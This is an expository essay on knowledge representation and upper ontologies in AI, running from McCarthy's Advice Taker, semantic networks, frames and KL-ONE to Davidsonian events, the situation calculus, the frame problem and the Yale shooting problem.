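# Upper ontologies and knowledge representation in AI: giving a machine a foundation of concepts and relations

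## What it takes to give a machine concepts

Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to write down facts and rules so that a machine can draw conclusions from them. An upper ontology is the most general layer of such a representation, a formal account of what an object, event, quality or part is. It is meant to hold in every subject, so that people who describe anatomy, banking or kitchens can place their own terms under it. The effort to build one goes back to the logic programs of the late 1950s. The language models of the 2020s acquired much of the same knowledge in a different way.

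The facts a machine needs are very ordinary. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), a report on a project that had spent a decade writing common sense into a computer by hand, gives the example that halving a lump of peanut butter produces two smaller lumps of peanut butter, whereas halving a table does not produce two smaller tables. A computer starts without this knowledge, and textbooks and encyclopedias, even those for children, are unlikely to include it because telling it to someone would probably confuse or insult them.

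### Half a lump and half a table

First-order logic is the standard notation for facts like this. It has names for single things, such as lump1. It has predicates, which stand for properties of things or relations between them, such as PeanutButter(x) or PartOf(y, x). It has connectives (∧ for "and", ¬ for "not", → for "if … then") and two quantifiers, ∀ for "every" and ∃ for "there is at least one". The peanut-butter half of Lenat's example comes out as:

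∀x ∀y (PeanutButter(x) ∧ PartOf(y, x) → PeanutButter(y))

In English, the rule is that for every x and y, if x is peanut butter and y is part of x, then y is peanut butter. The rule leaves out cutting, which is an event with a before and an after and has to be represented separately.

Suppose a program has the rule that any part of a piece of peanut butter is also peanut butter, and someone adds two facts, PeanutButter(lump1) and PartOf(half1, lump1). Then PeanutButter(half1) follows, although nobody entered it. Logicians say that the first three sentences entail the fourth, meaning that no interpretation of the symbols makes the three true and the fourth false. Replacing PeanutButter with P17 throughout would not affect the derivation, because it doesn't depend on what the name means in English. A store of such sentences is a knowledge base. The sentences that people enter as given are its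 axioms, and the program that derives new ones is an inference engine.

Quantifiers can nest, and then their order matters. Gruber (1993), in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, used the sentence that every writer is misunderstood by some reader:

∀w (Writer(w) → ∃r ∃d (Reader(r) ∧ Document(d) ∧ Writes(w, d) ∧ Reads(r, d) ∧ ¬Understands(r, d)))

The reader who fails to understand may be different for each writer. With ∃r at the front, the sentence would instead mean that a single reader has failed to understand something by each writer.

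Tables need a rule of their own. Leaving them out of the peanut-butter rule is not enough, because a machine that cannot derive Table(half2) cannot derive ¬Table(half2) either; it simply has no answer. So someone must add that no proper part of a table (any part short of the whole) is a table:

∀x ∀y (Table(x) ∧ ProperPartOf(y, x) → ¬Table(y))

### One rule for every substance

Water behaves like peanut butter when divided, and so do milk, sand and tar. One could write the rule again for each. A single rule about all of them would be better, but the notation so far does not allow it, because first-order quantifiers range over things, and PeanutButter is a predicate. The way round is to turn the predicate into a thing. The textbook chapter *Ontologies and Knowledge-Based Systems* (2010) uses the term reification for this step and illustrates it with colours. If red(a) means that block a is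 red, one can only ask whether a block is red. Write color(a, red) instead, and red becomes something with a name, so that one can ask what colour the block is. The same step turns PeanutButter(lump1) into InstanceOf(lump1, PeanutButter), and a variable k can now stand for any kind of thing:

∀k ∀x ∀y (InstanceOf(x, k) ∧ PartOf(y, x) → InstanceOf(y, k))

This is false. Let k be Table, and every table leg is a table. The rule needs a condition that admits peanut butter and water and keeps out tables, and nothing about peanut butter in particular will supply it. It takes a more general category, stuff as opposed to object:

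∀k ∀x ∀y (SubclassOf(k, Stuff) ∧ InstanceOf(x, k) ∧ PartOf(y, x) → InstanceOf(y, k))

The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), a public upper ontology from the early 2000s, contains this axiom almost symbol for symbol in its *Substance* entry. The opposite category is *CorpuscularObject*, for things whose parts have properties that the whole does not share. SUMO declares the two disjoint, so nothing can belong to both. Philosophers make the same distinction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Mass Expressions* (2012) gives two of the usual tests for stuff. Stuff is dissective, since half of some water is water, whereas half a flower is not a flower. It is also cumulative, since two portions of water together are a portion of water, whereas two cats together are not a cat.

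The general rule saves a great deal of writing. Anyone who adds tar to the knowledge base now enters one line, SubclassOf(Tar, Stuff), and every rule about stuff applies to it. Lenat gave another example from the Cyc project, which had about a thousand occupations. One assertion that any two professions are likely to be independent unless one is a special case of the other, plus a thousand lines such as "surgeons are doctors", made another million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons" unnecessary. The purpose of an upper ontology is to save this work. However, a mistake near the top also affects everything below it. If someone accidentally files Table under Stuff, the rules imply that every splinter of a table is a table.

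### Instance and subclass

The English word "is" covers two relations that the rules above keep apart. In "this lump is peanut butter", a single thing is an instance of a class. In "peanut butter is food", one class is a subclass of another, which means that every instance of the first is an instance of the second. Two axioms fix how they behave:

∀a ∀b ∀c (SubclassOf(a, b) ∧ SubclassOf(b, c) → SubclassOf(a, c))

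∀x ∀a ∀b (InstanceOf(x, a) ∧ SubclassOf(a, b) → InstanceOf(x, b))

The second axiom yields inheritance, which means that whatever is true of all food is also true of this lump, and nobody has to enter it separately. A class covers more than its present members. *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology* describes the class Cat as including all the cats that ever existed, will exist or could exist.

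Subclass links are transitive, unlike instance links. The *Upper CYC Ontology flat file* (1997), which Cyc's developer Cycorp released for anyone to use, makes Water a subclass of Oxide and also an instance of ChemicalCompoundType, a class whose members are themselves classes. A puddle of water is therefore an oxide, but not a type of chemical compound. Such links were hard to compare across early knowledge bases because their builders named them differently. *Enabling Technology For Knowledge Sharing* lists Isa, AKO, Subsumes and Parent as different systems' names for what was really the same relation.

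The distinction also exposes a fault in the stuff rule. A class of one-kilogram lumps of peanut butter is a subclass of PeanutButter, and hence of Stuff, so the rule entails that every crumb of a one-kilogram lump is itself a one-kilogram lump. Cycorp can avoid this because its file treats being stuff-like as a property of the class itself. The condition in the rule becomes InstanceOf(k, StuffType), and since a subclass does not inherit its parent's instance links, the class of one-kilogram lumps does not get the label from PeanutButter. Someone has to label each class of stuff separately. The file, for example, lists salt water as a type of stuff even though it is already a subclass of water.

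Even the repaired rule fails when the parts are small enough, which is why Cycorp's file mentions "granules". A part of peanut butter smaller than a piece of peanut or a glob of peanut oil is no longer peanut butter, and for wood the limit is a single plant cell. One can add a size condition to the rule or treat it as a default, a conclusion that stands until something contradicts it. Lenat regarded all such assertions as defaults.

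The same file applies the test to time as well as matter. Any part of a film of someone walking still shows walking, as long as it covers at least one step. But five seconds from a thirty-second film of someone cutting an orange into quarters do not show an orange being quartered. A person counts as stuff-like in time, because Albert Einstein during his Princeton years was still a person, although half of his body would not have been.

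### What a representation does, and what it assumes

In *What Is a Knowledge Representation?*, Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) distinguished five roles that a knowledge representation plays at once. One role is to be a surrogate for real things, so a program that plans the assembly of a bicycle works on stand-ins for wheels and chains. Another is to be a set of ontological commitments, or decisions about the terms in which to think about the world. Davis and colleagues compared these commitments to strong glasses, which bring some things into focus and blur others. For example, an engineer who treats a circuit as components joined by instantaneous signals has no terms for the electromagnetic wave passing through a resistor.

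Third, a representation is a fragment of a theory of intelligent reasoning, because it determines which conclusions are permissible and sometimes which are worth drawing. Logic determines only which are permissible. The stuff rule licenses a separate conclusion about every crumb in the jar, and something else has to stop the program from drawing them all. A representation also has two practical roles, as a medium for efficient computation and as a medium in which people write things down for the machine and for one another. These demands can conflict. A very general axiom is short and easy to read, but it matches far more facts, so the inference engine has more inferences to try.

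Davis and colleagues concluded from the surrogate role that every description of the natural world leaves something out, because the only perfect stand-in for a thing is the thing itself. A program that reasons about the natural world long enough and broadly enough will therefore reach false conclusions, even if each step is sound. The crumb below the granule is a small example of this.

The phrase "ontological commitment" comes from philosophy. In his 1948 essay *On What There Is*, Quine proposed the test that most philosophers still start from. Under this test, a theory is committed to exactly those things that its variables must be able to refer to for the theory to be true. "Some dogs are white" commits a speaker to dogs, but not to doghood or whiteness as further entities. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" commits the speaker to species. The two versions of the peanut-butter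 rule differ in the same way. In the first, the variables range over lumps and their parts. In the second, k ranges over kinds, and once the knowledge base contains SubclassOf(PeanutButter, Stuff), it follows that at least one kind exists.

Quine allowed anyone who dislikes this to paraphrase the sentence so that it no longer requires the unwanted entities. Here the paraphrase is the long list of separate rules, one for each substance, that the general rule was meant to replace. An engineer who wants one general rule instead of that list has to include kinds in the ontology.

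Quine stressed that the test shows only what a theory requires to exist, not whether those things do exist. The test has also proved hard to state exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* discusses versions defined only in terms of things that actually exist. These versions cannot distinguish a theory of centaurs from a theory of unicorns, because neither centaurs nor unicorns exist.

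Gruber took the word "ontology" from philosophy and gave it its current meaning in computing: "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization is the set of objects, concepts and relations that someone assumes to exist in an area of interest. Every knowledge base depends on one, even if only implicitly. An ontology makes it explicit through a vocabulary with explanations for human readers and axioms that limit how the terms may combine. In the peanut-butter case, SubclassOf(PeanutButter, Stuff) belongs in the ontology, while InstanceOf(lump1, PeanutButter) is a particular fact that a knowledge base adds to it. Gruber was concerned with sharing knowledge between programs. Two programs that adopt the same ontology can exchange assertions and queries without contradicting its definitions, even if they work differently inside, but neither is guaranteed to be able to answer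 the other's queries.

### Layers, and what the top one must cover

Ontologies usually come in layers. The upper layer holds categories that every subject needs, such as stuff, object, event and part. A middle layer holds categories that many but not all subjects share, such as food, furniture, buildings and purchases. Below that, a domain ontology holds the terms of one subject. A food inspector's might distinguish grades of peanut butter and the contaminants found in each. SUMO's developers distribute it as a general core, a mid-level file and a couple of dozen others, including one on dining in which a bakery is a subclass of business. Lower layers inherit rules from higher ones, so the food inspector doesn't need to add a rule that half a jar of peanut butter is still peanut butter.

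A machine needs many more concepts than stuff and object. Lenat's list of what common sense involves includes causality, time, space, substances, intention, contradiction, uncertainty, belief, emotion and planning, and Lenat's examples show why a machine needs such knowledge even to read. To understand "the box is in the pen" and "the pen is in the box", it has to know the usual sizes of objects, which determine whether a pen is an enclosure or a writing tool. Another example requires knowledge of events, time and causes. Mary pours water into a kettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into a cup. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so a translator has to know that the water was heated in between. A third example requires knowledge of other people's minds. Police arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence", and only a reader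 who knows what police and demonstrators tend to want can tell who "they" are.

People can write all this down, axiom by axiom, or a machine can learn it from data, in practice mostly from text. Lenat's group set out to write it down in 1984, arguing that a machine can learn only things close to what it already knows, and so needs a large stock of knowledge before it can learn much. The main product of the second approach is the language model. It is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which engineers train on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, and then usually train further to follow instructions. Nobody gives it the stuff rule. If it answers correctly about half a table, it does so because training adjusted the numbers, and there may be no single place in the network where someone could read off the rule. Language models now routinely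 resolve sentences like the one about the police, although Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together could not do so.

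## Logic, networks and frames, 1959 to 1985

The plan to give a machine common sense by writing axioms for it began with John McCarthy, who had coined the name "artificial intelligence" a few years earlier. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which would store logical sentences and act on what it could deduce from them. A user would improve its behaviour by telling it another fact, without having to rewrite the program or even know much about what was already in it.

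### From the desk to the airport

McCarthy worked through one example, in which someone at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The facts include these:

at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county)

walkable(home), drivable(county), want(at(I, airport))

A rule makes *at* transitive, so the desk is also in the county. Another covers walking:

at(I, x) ∧ at(x, z) ∧ at(y, z) ∧ walkable(z) → can(go(x, y, walking))

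Substituting the desk for x, the car for y and home for z, the program derives that I can walk from the desk to the car. A similar rule covers driving within the county. Under other rules, going somewhere puts me there, and if one action makes a second possible and the second achieves something I want, I should do the first. The program ends with do(go(desk, car, walking)).

The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said in *Discussion of the Paper* that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected that *at* is not transitive if it means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", since otherwise everything would be near everything else. He also argued that the conclusion does not really follow, because a taxi might be cheaper or one might cancel the flight. Above all, he wanted to know how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick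 out the few that mattered.

McCarthy replied that *at* stood only for the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it, and that the example was meant to show a kind of reasoning, not to solve a practical problem. Without the general rules, a county with a thousand known places would need hundreds of thousands of sentences of the form "it is possible to drive from here to there", which nobody keeps in memory. McCarthy accepted that real problems would need a far more complex model, but thought that the small one already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that the rest would be easy to add once those were solved.

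The taxi is harder to deal with than this reply suggests. If someone told the program about taxis, it might derive that I should call one, but it would still derive that I should walk to the car. In standard logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion, so telling the program more can add to its advice but not correct it.

### Networks, frames and scripts

Other researchers doubted that separate sentences were the right unit at all. M. Ross Quillian, in doctoral work of 1966, stored the meanings of words as a semantic network, a set of nodes joined by labelled links. A small one, of the kind that Quillian later used with the psychologist Allan Collins, looks like this:

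- canary —is-a→ bird —is-a→ animal
- canary —colour→ yellow
- bird —can→ fly
- animal —has→ skin

A program can find out whether a canary has skin by following two is-a links. Collins and Quillian reported in 1969 that people also took longer to confirm that a canary has skin than that it can sing, as expected if they were following the same links. Quillian's original program compared two words by searching outward from both until the searches met. For "cry" and "comfort" they met at "sad", and the program printed that to cry is to make a sad sound and that to comfort can be to make something less sad. The links partly answer Bar-Hillel, because the program searches nearby concepts first.

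Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, wanted bigger pieces. The ingredients of most theories were "too minute, local, and unstructured" to explain how well common sense works. Minsky's alternative was the frame, which Minsky defined as "a data structure for representing a stereotyped situation", such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. The top of a frame holds what is always true of the situation. Below are slots, which particular facts have to fill and which can set conditions on what fills them. A slot usually comes with a default. Minsky's birthday party comes out roughly as follows:

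| Slot | Condition | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Host | a child | |
| Present | must please the host; bought and wrapped | |
| Food | | cake, ice cream, hot dogs |
| Games | | hide-and-seek |
| Clothes | | Sunday best |

Minsky applied the frame to a story in which Jane, invited to Jack's party, wonders whether he would like a kite. She goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, and it makes no sound. The story never mentions a present or a lack of money. A reader who has the frame knows that the kite could fill the present slot and that presents have to be bought, and so understands from the silent piggy bank that Jane has no money for the kite.

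Roger Schank, a computer scientist, and Robert Abelson, a social psychologist, did something similar for sequences of events. Their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* is best known for its restaurant script, which has roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner) and props (tables, a menu, food, a bill). The customer starts out hungry and with money, and ends up less hungry and with less money. The script has four scenes, entering, ordering, eating and leaving, each broken down into a few primitive acts, including PTRANS (a change of physical location), ATRANS (a change of possession) and INGEST (taking something into the body). Given the story "John went to a restaurant, ordered lobster, paid and left" and asked what John ate, a program matches the sentences to the script, finds INGEST between the ordering and the paying, and answers "lobster". If John instead storms out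 before the food arrives, the program needs another track through the script, which someone must already have written.

### What does a link mean?

Networks and frames were easy to draw, which hid ambiguities in their meaning. In the network above, the link from *canary* to *yellow* could mean that every canary is yellow, that a typical one is, or that some are. Someone writing this in logic would have to choose between ∀x (Canary(x) → Yellow(x)) and ∃x (Canary(x) ∧ Yellow(x)), and would have no ready way to express "typical". In *What's in a Link* (1975), William Woods complained that people who built semantic networks seldom specified which meaning they intended. In one of his examples, a node with links to *telephone* and *black* could represent the idea of a black telephone, whether or not any exist, or assert that telephones are black. Programs that interpreted the links differently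 would draw different conclusions from the same diagram.

In *What IS-A Is and Isn't* (1983), Ronald Brachman listed the uses of is-a, the most popular link. Besides the instance and subclass relations, he found is-a links that meant one description contains another, links that restricted what could fill a slot, and links that joined an individual to an abstraction, as in "the eagle is an endangered species". No single eagle is an endangered species, so a program that passes this property down the link to individual eagles draws a false conclusion.

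Brachman's *I Lied about the Trees* (1985) discussed a further difficulty with defaults. If every property in a frame is a default, whoever adds an entry can cancel any of them, and can classify something as an elephant even if it has no trunk and isn't grey. Such a frame doesn't define what an elephant is, and a program can't use it to work out for itself that something is an elephant, because no set of properties is ever sufficient.

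Patrick Hayes drew a more deflationary conclusion in *The Logic of Frames* (1979). As *Frame-Based Systems*, an encyclopedia entry by Bernhard Nebel, recounts, Hayes held that most of what frames offered was new syntax for parts of first-order logic. The top of the party frame shows why:

∀x (Party(x) → ∃y ∃z (Host(x, y) ∧ Child(y) ∧ Present(x, z) ∧ Pleases(z, y)))

Each slot becomes a relation and each condition a predicate on what fills it. The defaults resist translation, since "there is cake unless you hear otherwise" depends on what the program has and hasn't heard, and Hayes treated them as a real addition. Grouping the facts also helps a program to find them. That is a matter of how it searches, though, and leaves the meaning of the facts unchanged. Hayes seems to me—

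and evidently seemed to those who built the next systems—to have been right about meaning, since they went on to define their frames by translation into logic.

### Everyday physics, all of it

Hayes also thought that the logicians had been working on too small a scale. In the *Naive Physics Manifesto*, written in 1978, Hayes called for a formal account of everything ordinary people know about the physical world, including shapes, surfaces, support, movement, substances and heat. Hayes wanted to formalize all of this together because a theory of a toy world has too few axioms to fix what its symbols mean. Suppose a theory of blocks on a table has one relation, On, with the axiom that if a is on b then b is not on a. The axiom is also true if On means "is heavier than". Only further axioms, linking On to falling, pushing and weight, rule out the unwanted readings, and those concepts need axioms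 of their own. Hayes therefore wanted many concepts with many axioms joining them, and wanted people to write these before they worried about programs that would use them.

Hayes used liquids as his test case. A solid object can be tracked as it moves, but coffee has no shape of its own, and once someone tops up the cup, the old coffee can't be distinguished from the new. Hayes therefore identified a body of liquid by the place that holds it, so the coffee in the cup remains one thing as its level rises and falls, just as a river stays the same river while its water changes. To describe change, he used *histories*, pieces of space-time with natural boundaries, such as the inside of the cup from filling to emptying. If the cup tips over, its history meets that of a falling stream, which meets that of a wet patch spreading over the table. At the table's edge nothing supports the liquid, so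 it falls again, and the axioms imply that the floor gets wet. Hayes also meant histories to avoid the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. This problem is unrelated to Minsky's frames.

McCarthy shared the aim but objected in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that histories burden most everyday reasoning for no benefit. People reason about physical things without exact quantities or a clear line between what they are looking at and the rest of the world. For example, a person can find the height of a building by timing the fall of a barometer dropped from the roof, but it takes common sense to see that the formula for falling bodies applies.

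### McDermott changes sides

The notes were a response to Drew McDermott of Yale, whose *A Critique of Pure Reason* appeared in *Computational Intelligence* in 1987. Reichgelt (1987), in a review, listed Hayes, McCarthy and McDermott himself among those who had held the position under attack. They had held that programs need a great deal of knowledge, that people can write it down before they write the programs, and that a program uses it mainly by deduction. McDermott now thought the last claim was wrong, because "very few interesting inferences are deductions". Someone who sees an empty soda cup and concludes that somebody drank the soda has found a likely explanation, but the premises do not entail it. McDermott considered six defences of the logical programme and rejected them all. One was that a second theory, a metatheory, could direct the use of the first. McDermott answered that a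 metatheory powerful enough to do this would amount to ordinary programming.

The journal printed a set of replies, and several went further than McDermott had. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) took up his question of whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. Answering it draws on topology, geometry and the behaviour of wire. Logic is attractive because one could write all of this knowledge in one language and expect it to work together, a hope Bobrow and Stefik called "a bit of a pipe dream". Logic can show that a line of reasoning is sound, but it does not find that reasoning. A new fact is also of little use until someone works out where it applies; as they put it, "it takes knowledge to add knowledge." They also rejected writing the knowledge down before building a program, because in their experience people discover what is missing by building one and watching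 an expert disagree with it.

In *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, a draft reply, Hewitt (1986) identified contradiction as the root problem. One well-made model of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant entails that the plant is safe on a given day, and another entails that it is not. Deduction works inside each model but cannot settle which to believe, so people have to debate it. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) argued that beliefs alone do not determine what an agent will infer. Most valid conclusions are a waste of time, and which ones are worth drawing depends on what the agent wants. Doyle nevertheless kept the part of the programme that McDermott had given up, holding that preferences and plans can also be written down in advance.

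*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a set of notes in McCarthy's files, defends deduction against the complaint that few inferences are deductions. Someone who has never studied geometry may see by intuition that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but since Euclid it has also been possible to deduce this. Everyday physics might likewise become deductive after many years of slow work. This is a fair answer to the complaint, but it leaves open Bar-Hillel's old question of how the machine finds its premises. McCarthy also predicts that anyone who devises a rival notation able to express general common sense will end up "reintroducing most of logic". Hayes had already shown this for frames.

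### KL-ONE and the price of one more operator

While that argument went on, others asked how much deduction a machine could afford. KL-ONE, which grew out of Brachman's doctoral thesis of 1977, was a frame system with definitions. Its authors could mark a concept as primitive, like *dog*, for which nobody can list sufficient conditions, or define it exactly from other concepts. In the simplified notation that researchers later used, a person who has children, all of them doctors, is:

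(AND person (SOME child) (ALL child doctor))

A parent is (AND person (SOME child)). Anything that fits this description must also be a person, so person *subsumes* parent. *Subsumption in CLASSIC*, a paper on one of KL-ONE's descendants, calls testing for subsumption the fundamental operation on descriptions. A program called a classifier used this test to place each new concept in the hierarchy. Nobody had to draw the is-a link by hand, and the link always meant subsumption.

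Brachman, Fikes and Levesque (1983) built KRYPTON with one component for defining terms and another for stating what is true. They separated the two because frame languages were good at forming descriptions but poor at asserting facts, and logic had the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

All this depends on a subsumption test that is correct and reasonably fast. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, compared two small languages. The smaller has only AND, ALL and SOME, as in the examples above. To test whether one description subsumes another, a program flattens both into lists of conditions and checks that each condition in the first has a match in the second. The time this takes grows at most with the square of the descriptions' length.

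The larger language adds a single operator, RESTR, which narrows a relation. With it one can write (ALL (RESTR child female) doctor), meaning that every daughter is a doctor. It looks harmless, but consider someone who fits both of these descriptions:

(ALL (RESTR child (SOME pet)) doctor)

(ALL (RESTR child (ALL pet cat)) doctor)

If every child with a pet is a doctor, and every child whose pets are all cats is a doctor, then all the children are doctors, written (ALL child doctor). The second condition covers a child with no pets because, in logic, "all its pets are cats" is true when there are none. Neither condition is enough alone, so the program has to consider children with and without pets separately. Twenty such yes-or-no questions can produce over a million combinations.

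Brachman and Levesque proved that the difficulty comes from the larger language itself, not from the matching method. They showed how to turn a well-known hard problem, deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can never be true, into a question about subsumption in that language. No known method always solves that problem in time bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length. They wrote that the computation needed for reasoning was "perilously sensitive to small changes" in the language. The result concerns the worst case, which the descriptions people actually write may never come near, but a designer who promises to answer every question within a set time has to plan for it.

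A designer can therefore have any two of three things: an expressive language, an inference engine that finds every conclusion that follows, and a guarantee that it will finish quickly. Complete inference methods exist for full first-order logic, but they may run forever when a conclusion does not follow. The language without RESTR allows fast and complete inference but is less expressive. The third option is to miss some conclusions, and many designers chose it without telling users which ones. *A Four-Valued Semantics for Frame-Based Description Languages* offered a more principled way to do this, using a weaker definition of what follows. Under its semantics, a statement may be true, false, both or neither, so a program can no longer assume that a child either has a pet or has none. The conclusion about the doctors then no longer follows, and the program does not have to work through the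 cases.

The designers of OWL, the web's ontology language, later had to make the same choice. The choice is awkward for an upper ontology because its most useful axioms are often the most general. For example, the general rule about stuff needs a variable that ranges over kinds, which KL-ONE's description language lacks.

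## Events, change and the frame problem, 1963 to 1997

Most rules about peanut butter or canaries can ignore time. "John gave Mary a book" cannot, because a gift is something that happens. The obvious way to write it is with a three-place predicate:

Gave(John, Mary, book1)

The predicate in Gave(John, Mary, book1) has three places, which leaves no room to add that John gave Mary the book last August in the library. One could define another predicate with five places, Gave5(John, Mary, book1, August, library), but an inference engine would not connect the two predicates because their names are similar. The new sentence does not entail Gave(John, Mary, book1), so a machine could store the fact that John gave Mary the book in the library and be unable to conclude that he gave it to her.

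Extra axioms could link the two predicates, but a verb with five optional details would already need 32 predicates, one for each combination, and axioms to link them. Another option is to give the verb every argument place it might need and leave the unused ones blank. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, who had drawn attention to the problem, objected that nobody could be sure how many places to provide.

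Donald Davidson, also a philosopher, proposed a better way in a 1967 essay that he later included in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). The verb gets one hidden place, for the event itself:

∃e (Gave(John, Mary, book1, e) ∧ In(e, library) ∧ During(e, August))

There was an event e in which John gave the book to Mary, and e took place in the library and in August. Since "A and B" entails A, a program can drop any detail and still infer the rest. A speaker can also keep adding details about the event without limit, as one can when describing a house.

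This is the step that turned PeanutButter from a predicate into a thing, and by Quine's test it commits anyone who takes it to the existence of events. Later writers also moved the participants out of the verb:

∃e (Giving(e) ∧ Giver(e, John) ∧ Recipient(e, Mary) ∧ Gift(e, book1) ∧ In(e, library))

If Mary received a book from someone unknown, a knowledge base that treats events as objects can record the event and leave out the giver. Cyc was among the systems that took this approach.

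Davidson thought that ordinary talk already relies on events. Someone who makes the excuse "I didn't know it was loaded" admits to pulling the trigger on purpose but denies shooting the victim on purpose. Davidson took the pulling and the shooting to be one event under two descriptions. This causes trouble with some adverbs. If Susan swims across the English Channel in fifteen hours, she is slow for a crossing but fast for a swim. If the crossing and the swim are the same event, that event is both slow and not slow. Davidson set the difficulty aside because it is not limited to events. A man can be a short basketball player and still be a tall man. An engineer whose ontology includes kinds can avoid the contradiction by writing SlowFor(e, Crossing) instead of Slow(e).

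### Everything an action leaves alone

Before the gift John had the book, and afterwards Mary had it. McCarthy sketched a notation for such changes in 1963, and McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, developed it into the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant, which nobody can describe in full. A fluent is something whose truth or value can differ from one situation to another, such as who has the book. The function *result* takes an action and a situation and returns the situation that the action leads to. In a slightly simplified form, an axiom for giving is:

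Has(x, b, s) → Has(y, b, result(give(x, y, b), s))

If x has b in situation s, then y has b in the situation that results when x gives it to y.

McCarthy and Hayes considered a person who has a phone book and a telephone, and a friend who is at home. They wanted to derive that if the person looks up the friend's number and dials it, the two will be in conversation. They could not, because their axioms did not imply that the caller still had the telephone after looking up the number, or that the friend was still at home. They had to add both facts explicitly, and saw that *n* actions and *m* fluents might need *mn* such additions.

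With 100 actions and 100 fluents, that comes to 10,000. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the figure at about twice the product, because a program needs one axiom to show that a true fluent stays true and another to show that a false one stays false. That makes some 20,000 axioms, minus a few for the fluents that actions do change. Almost all are uninteresting. Picking up a book does not change its colour, and neither does opening a door or, in one of their examples, electing a new Prime Minister of Canada. The frame problem is the difficulty of avoiding this list.

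The same telephone call illustrates a second difficulty, the qualification problem, which is that one cannot list every condition an action needs in order to work. Someone may have torn out the page or inked over the number, or the telephone system may be down. One can add a condition to the axiom for each of these, but something else could still prevent the call.

The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot taking a teacup out of a cupboard. Any spoon in the cup moves too, although the axiom for moving a cup doesn't mention spoons. A remedy for the frame problem can make this worse, since a rule that everything else stays where it was would imply that the spoon is still in the cupboard.

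### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

The natural remedy is a single rule that an action changes nothing unless there is reason to think it does. Ordinary logic cannot express this rule because new premises never remove old conclusions, as in the example of the Advice Taker and the taxi. McCarthy and Hayes suggested adding an operator for "normally", but warned that their ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless".

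By 1980 there were several worked-out logics of this kind, which researchers call nonmonotonic. Raymond Reiter's default logic adds rules with a consistency condition. For example, if x is a bird, and x flying is consistent with everything else believed, then x flies. Once someone adds that x is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, the rule no longer applies. Defaults can also conflict. Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, gave the example of Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, there are two consistent sets of beliefs about Nixon, one for each default. Reiter called such sets extensions. If a conclusion must appear in every extension, we can't conclude either that Nixon was a pacifist or that he wasn't.

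McCarthy's circumscription handles exceptions directly. The axioms include a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", and circumscription counts as abnormal only what the axioms force to be. A model is an interpretation that makes all the axioms true. It is minimal if no otherwise comparable model has a set of abnormalities that is a proper subset of its own. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

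McCarthy proposed to solve the frame problem with this method by treating every change as an abnormality. Steve Hanks and McDermott tried it at Yale in 1986 on a very small story.

### Load, wait, shoot

Someone is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots the person with it. In slightly simplified notation, Hanks and McDermott used these four axioms, which hold for every fact f, event e and situation s:

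1. Holds(alive, s0)
2. Holds(loaded, result(load, s))
3. Holds(loaded, s) → Ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ ¬Holds(alive, result(shoot, s))
4. Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → Holds(f, result(e, s))

Axiom 4 replaces all the frame axioms with one rule, that a fact persists through an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. The situation after loading is s1, the one after waiting is s2 and the one after shooting is s3.

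If we work forward from the start, nothing forces loading to be abnormal for being alive, so the person is alive in s1, where the gun is loaded by axiom 2. Nothing forces waiting to be abnormal for anything, so in s2 the person is still alive and the gun is still loaded. Axiom 3 then makes the person dead in s3, and this death is the only abnormality.

We can also reason backward from the end. Nothing yet forces the shot to be abnormal, so we assume it isn't. Then by axiom 3 the gun was not loaded in s2. But by axiom 2 it was loaded in s1, so by axiom 4 waiting must have been abnormal with respect to being loaded. In this case the gun became unloaded during the wait and the person survives, again with one abnormality.

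| Situation | Intended model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| s1, after loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| s2, after waiting | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| s3, after shooting | dead, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| Abnormality | death at the shot | unloading during the wait |

Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both models are minimal. About s3, the axioms imply only that the person is alive or dead, which would be true without them. The gun is still loaded at the end of the intended model because there is no axiom that firing empties it. Default logic produces the same two outcomes, as does a third logic that McDermott himself had devised with Jon Doyle.

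A human reader sees that the second model is absurd, since nothing in the story could have unloaded the gun. The logic compares sets of abnormalities and ignores when they occur, so it cannot rank the first model above the second. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which picks out the intended one, and Vladimir Lifschitz found a way to put such an ordering into circumscription. Hanks and McDermott objected that if someone has to work out the right preference for each sort of problem, that preference is the real theory of the reasoning, and the circumscription axioms are "hopefully harmless decorations". Preferring late abnormalities also fails as a general rule. If someone parks a car on Monday and finds it gone on Wednesday evening, the rule implies that it was stolen that evening.

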